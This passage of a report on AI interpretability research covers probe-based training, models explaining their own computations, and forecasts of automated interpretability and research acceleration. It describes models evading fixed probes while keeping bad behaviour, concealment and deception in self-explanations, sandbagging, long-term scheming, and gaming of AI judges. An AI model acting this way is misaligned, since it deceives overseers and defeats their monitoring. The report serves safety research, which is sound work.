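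*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested the trade-off on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. At each step, the model wrote replies, probes scored the activations behind them, and training pushed the activations towards what the probes classed as harmless or honest. With fixed probes, the models learned to satisfy the probes and kept the bad behaviour. Refitting the probes after every model update substantially reduced harmful replies and improved honesty. A new probe trained afterwards still detected harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as before.

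One odd result came from training a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused harmful requests. After training, it answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, on the grounds that a "bomb" can mean a delicious dish. The answer was harmless, but probably not what a developer wanted. The probes could push the model away from harm without specifying what it should do instead.

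Whether probes keep working also depends on the training method. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that they did when training used preferences between pairs of replies, but that the model partly evaded the probe when ordinary fine-tuning included the probe's score as a penalty.

These studies are good evidence against a blanket rule that developers should never train on internal signals, which the 2026 paper attributes to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. They are much weaker evidence about scheming. The researchers refitted the harmfulness probes using 750 replies labelled harmful and 750 labelled harmless. No such labelled data exists for secret goals in frontier models, so developers couldn't refit a probe for those in the same way.

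A third option is to use an audit to find and fix the cause of a fault. For instance, a developer can correct the mismatched training examples behind Opus 4.6's Russian replies without penalising the model for being caught. Steinhardt favours this direction. Models are usually trained on ratings of their replies, a method he compares to electroshock therapy. He would rather understand how training data leads to behaviour.

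An audit can lose its value if a developer keeps revising a model until it passes, even if the audit is never used in training. Suppose an audit has a 20% chance of missing a certain fault, and five successive versions of the model all have that fault. If the chances are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one version will pass.

### Should models explain themselves?

Another trade-off concerns which model should do the explaining. A model might be the best source of information about its own computation, but it is also the least independent one. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, a study by Transluce and MIT, measured the size of the advantage. They used standard interpretability experiments to produce correct answers, then fine-tuned models to predict those answers on three tasks:

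- **Describing features.** The explainer receives a feature from the subject model and describes the text that activates it.
- **Predicting the effect of patching.** The subject model completes "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers insert activations from a sentence about Rome. The explainer predicts whether the answer will change, and to what.
- **Predicting the effect of a hint.** The subject model answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: B". The explainer predicts what it would answer without the hint.

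The table compares explainers built from the subject model with explainers built from a different model of about the same size. An AI judge scored the feature descriptions from 0 to 100. The other two rows give the percentage of predictions that were completely correct.

| Task | Subject model | Subject model, trained to explain itself | Different model, trained to explain it | Subject model, untrained |
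|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Hints | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

Models explained themselves best on all three tasks, but only after training. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, when the true share was about half. A larger model still didn't explain a smaller one as well as the smaller one explained itself. Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 at describing the smaller Llama's features, and 74.1 when the researchers first trained a layer to translate between the two models' activations.

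Self-explanation also needed less training data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final judge score, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its own final score, which was lower. Needing less data is useful if each correct answer requires a resource-intensive experiment.

None of this tests whether a model would explain itself honestly if it had something to hide. Only the explainer, a copy of the subject model, is retrained. It starts with everything the subject model has learned, possibly including a habit of concealment. Training rewards it for correct answers to questions that researchers can check, and it could learn to answer those well without becoming more truthful about questions they can't check. Li and colleagues say that people should always validate self-explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high, and warn that models that understand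 themselves better might also be better at deception.

An investigator who used a different model as a check and followed up every disagreement would spend a lot of time on false alarms. On the hint task, the self-explainer was right 83.4% of the time and the other model 58.1%, so on at least 25% of questions the self-explainer was right and the other model wrong. Running the real experiment on a random sample of answers is a better check, but a few deliberate falsehoods would be hard to pick out among the self-explainer's answers, because about 17% of them were wrong anyway.

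Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family, described Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B did itself, scoring 77.0. The advantage therefore seems to come from similar activations, so an explainer doesn't have to be a copy of the model under study. As a compromise, a developer that suspected a late stage of training had made a model deceptive could build the explainer from a version saved before that stage. That explainer might keep most of the accuracy without inheriting the deception, but it wouldn't help if the problem had started earlier.

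## When automation is expected and how the forecasts are faring

Interpretability agents need to become good before people lose their other ways of overseeing AI. In *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, Jacob Pfau expects AI to automate open-ended interpretability research between 2027 and 2030, with 66% confidence. He uses "open-ended" to mean developing whole new approaches, with AI running the entire process.

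Pfau's forecast builds on METR's estimates of AI time horizons, first published in March 2025. Since then, AI has advanced on METR's tests at nearly the fastest rate he considered. It has done much worse on the parts of research that require judgement.

### Rewarding a method for better predictions

Agents that look for new ways to describe a neural network need to know when they have found a good one. Pfau proposes to reward an interpretability method if it helps another AI make predictions about the subject model, either more accurately or with less computing power than black-box work would take. The proposal gives two AIs separate jobs:

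1. The inventor studies some practice tasks and writes an interpretability method as code.
2. A program runs the method on the subject model and stores the resulting description, which might be a set of features or circuits.
3. The applier attempts tasks that the inventor has never seen, without using the method. The program records its score and how much computing power it used.
4. The applier attempts the same tasks again with the method and the stored description.
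5. The inventor receives its reward and tries to write a better method.

The reward is the average, over all the unseen tasks, of

f(score with the method − score without it, computing power without the method − computing power with it)

where f sets how much each kind of improvement counts.

In one of Pfau's tasks, the applier has to predict how much each worked example in a prompt helps the subject model. The exact answer, called a Shapley value, averages an example's effect over every combination of the others, so ten examples require testing 1,024 combinations. Suppose the applier's estimates are off by 10 points after 200 runs of the subject model without the method, and by 6 points after 50 runs with it. The method gets credit for both the smaller error and the 150 runs saved. Computing the exact answer takes a lot of computation, but researchers only have to do it once and can then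 use it to score every new method.

Other tasks include predicting which training examples would improve the model most and finding the point in a response where the model becomes 90% confident of its final answer. Pfau thinks about 25 tasks would be enough.

Unseen tasks stop the inventor from writing a shortcut that works on only one problem. The applier doesn't learn during the process, so the description has to be usable as it is. Pfau also rules out AI judges as a source of reward, because the inventor would learn the judge's biases instead of explaining the subject model.

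The reward doesn't require anyone to understand the description. A commenter pointed out that this might automate something other than interpretability, and Pfau agreed that the results might not look like current interpretability methods. He kept the name because the method has to analyse the model's weights. He also conceded that f might need precise tuning, which could be too expensive to do by trial and error.

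The reward also doesn't count the time and computation needed to build the description. That makes sense if people will use the description many times, but a method that took months to run could score very well and still be useless in practice.

### From one hour to a thousand

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The latest Claude model at that point had a horizon of about 50 minutes, according to *interpreting the metr time horizons post*.

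Pfau estimates that open-ended interpretability research needs a horizon of 40 to 1,000 hours, or between one and 25 working weeks. He assumes that horizons double every 100 to 250 days. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the extremes work out as follows:

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Date if each takes 100 days | Date if each takes 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 5.3 | September 2026 | November 2028 |
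| 1,000 hours | 10.0 | December 2027 | January 2032 |

Pfau's range of 2027 to 2030 is narrower because the required horizon and the doubling time are unlikely to both be at their extremes. A middle case, with a required horizon of 200 hours and a doubling time of 175 days, gives November 2028.

The required horizon is the less reliable of the two inputs. Pfau based it on how long researchers take to produce interpretability papers, but some of that work can happen in parallel. If a 1,000-hour project consists of ten separate 100-hour pieces, an agent needs a horizon of only about 100 hours.

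However, Pfau writes in a footnote that research of this kind has a horizon 100 to 10,000 times longer than the problems in RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. People get about eight hours for each RE-Bench problem, so even 100 times longer would be about 800 hours, which is near the top of his range.

### What the automated research might produce

Pfau also gives odds for how far such research would get before it stalled for a year:

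| Outcome | Odds |
|---|---|
| The method decompiles the whole model into concepts that people understand | 5% |
| It finds circuits, features or similar structures that account for much of the model's performance | 35% |
| It produces a collection of task-specific tools that predict well but give people no systematic insight | 25% |
| Better black-box optimisation beats interpretability on every task | 15% |
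| Something else happens | 20% |

So Pfau puts the chance of learning how the model is organised at 40%. He also gives a 40% chance to the third and fourth outcomes, in which the research succeeds by its own measure but people learn little about the model's structure. He thinks the first outcome would come close to solving alignment.

In the second outcome, the explanation might fall short of the real model by the equivalent of a tenfold difference in computing power. OpenAI's 2024 autoencoder for GPT-4 already predicted text about that well, yet nobody would say it explained GPT-4. Such a result is therefore little evidence of understanding unless the structures also help with tasks nobody designed them for, which Pfau's reward would test.

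Even then, a method might not help with the questions that matter most for safety. Pfau is fairly hopeful, though, about distinguishing deliberate sandbagging from ordinary failure. One practice task is to estimate how well a model could do with the best possible prompt, and the structures that help with this should also help reveal a hidden ability.

He is much less hopeful about detecting a model that is scheming towards a long-term goal. If the goal reaches ten times further ahead than anything in the inputs used to develop the method, there is no clear reason for the method's description to include it. Researchers could instead reward methods for finding situations in which a model behaves badly, but that would require an AI judge, and with enough training the methods would learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Some alignment research can't start from a score, because the problem is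 to work out what a concept such as power-seeking means. An interpretability agent could therefore arrive on time and still be unable to rule out scheming, the danger that concerns people most.

### Time horizons in November 2026

METR updated its estimates on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

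The horizon grew from one hour to 40 in 20 months, doubling about every 115 days, which is close to the fast end of Pfau's range. AI has therefore reached the shortest horizon he thought might be enough, less than three months after the earliest date in the table. At the current pace, it would reach 1,000 hours in spring 2028.

METR's update shows no sign of a slowdown in the growth of time horizons, though one was reasonable to expect. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* noted that horizons had begun to double about every 3.5 months instead of every seven, and included a scenario in which they returned to the slower rate by the end of the year.

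The horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR had treated the human time for each task as exactly known, although some tasks had few successful attempts and METR had to estimate the time for those with none. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But if METR's human times are consistently too high or too low by as much as individual testers differ, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would move the 1,000-hour date by about four months at the current pace.

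ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a bias that could also make the doubling time wrong.

A 50% success rate is a more serious limitation for interpretability than for tasks where a program can tell which attempts worked. If nobody can tell which of an agent's findings are correct, people can't rely on any of them.

### How much faster research is going

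#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Time horizons measure what models can do in tests. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much models speed up real AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* came out on 5 November.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that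 about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, progress was faster than some well-informed people had expected. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

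Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, argues that researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. The reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) goes like this:

1. Models improve because of better algorithms and more training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
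2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have increased by a factor of four to nine.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

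The same model gives a rough estimate of how much this could speed up interpretability. With ten times the labour and no extra computing power, research that depends equally on both goes √10, or 3.2, times as fast. If interpretability depends more on labour, with an exponent of 0.8 instead of 0.5, it would go 10^0.8, or 6.3, times as fast and could start to catch up with the models it studies. That would strongly support the developers' case, but the estimate assumes that agents are as useful for interpretability as they are for improving algorithms, which METR's evidence doesn't show. Much of that evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

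#### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that, by its own measurements, it had met this goal. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that it expects could also work on safety and alignment.

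OpenAI published more detailed figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. They estimate how often coding agents complete research tasks without human help, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

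By October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so by this measure their horizon more than doubled in seven months. But they still needed help with about two thirds of the tasks that would fill a person's working day. OpenAI's claim to have an intern is fair under its own definition, which allows for human direction, though the system needs a lot of supervision.

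Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model. The low figure matters for interpretability because Goodfire had to modify such software before it could record the activations of a trillion-parameter model. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users of agents run up bills of $23,000 a day, which few independent groups could afford.

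### Do horizons carry over to interpretability?

OpenAI's agents succeeded less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, while METR's tests put the 50% horizon at around 40 hours. The two figures come from different kinds of task. A model must be able to attempt METR's tasks from a fixed description, whereas work inside a company often depends on unwritten context, and researchers may step in before an agent has had time to recover from a mistake.

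Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap undermines the best-known forecasts. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's work are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current rate. If the same delay applied to interpretability, the 1,000-hour date would move from spring 2028 to autumn 2029, still within Pfau's range. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts, and if that continues, the delay will keep growing.

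The gap isn't new, and the strongest models haven't closed it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of METR's original tasks. Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

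METR's own tests of judgement are closer to interpretability. For its November update, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The failure at designing evaluations is a bad sign for agents that investigate whole models, because much of that work is thinking of the right situation to test, as Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5 showed. METR (2026) had seen a related weakness in June, when it tested Mythos 5 on an open-ended research task and the model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several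 weeks. An interpretability agent with the same weakness could correctly run hundreds of experiments on an unimportant question.

Pfau's proposal partly avoids this problem. People would choose about 25 tasks and the reward formula, giving the inventor a score to improve. This would make open-ended research more like the well-specified work at which AI is advancing fastest. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, beat experienced researchers at fixing faults that benchmarks could measure. The approach still depends on people choosing tasks that reward real understanding. If they choose badly, faster agents will only reach Pfau's third or fourth outcome sooner.

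METR's time horizons are therefore a reasonable guide to when agents could search for methods under a reward like Pfau's, but a poor guide to when agents will decide for themselves what is worth explaining. The early part of Pfau's range now looks plausible for the search for methods.

### Whether agents will arrive in time

Forecasts for AI research in general are also relevant, because the developers expect general-purpose agents to do the interpretability work. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data, including the estimate that Claude led 26% of research and development in August. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI's target of March 2028 is a few months later.

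These dates rely on similar trends to Pfau's, so they are not independent confirmation. Todd's date is also based on only two estimates, made a few months apart.

For safety, the date automated interpretability arrives matters less than whether it arrives while people can still control AI by watching its behaviour. Pfau argues that it would be especially valuable then, because the new methods could strengthen that control. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that monitoring is getting harder, so that period may be ending just as agents become capable of interpretability research.

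*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Slowing AI development might help, but if interpretability depends on general-purpose agents, a slowdown would delay those agents along with the models they are supposed to explain. It would help more if developers used the time to have existing agents study existing models, or if specialised overseers could keep improving while general models did not.
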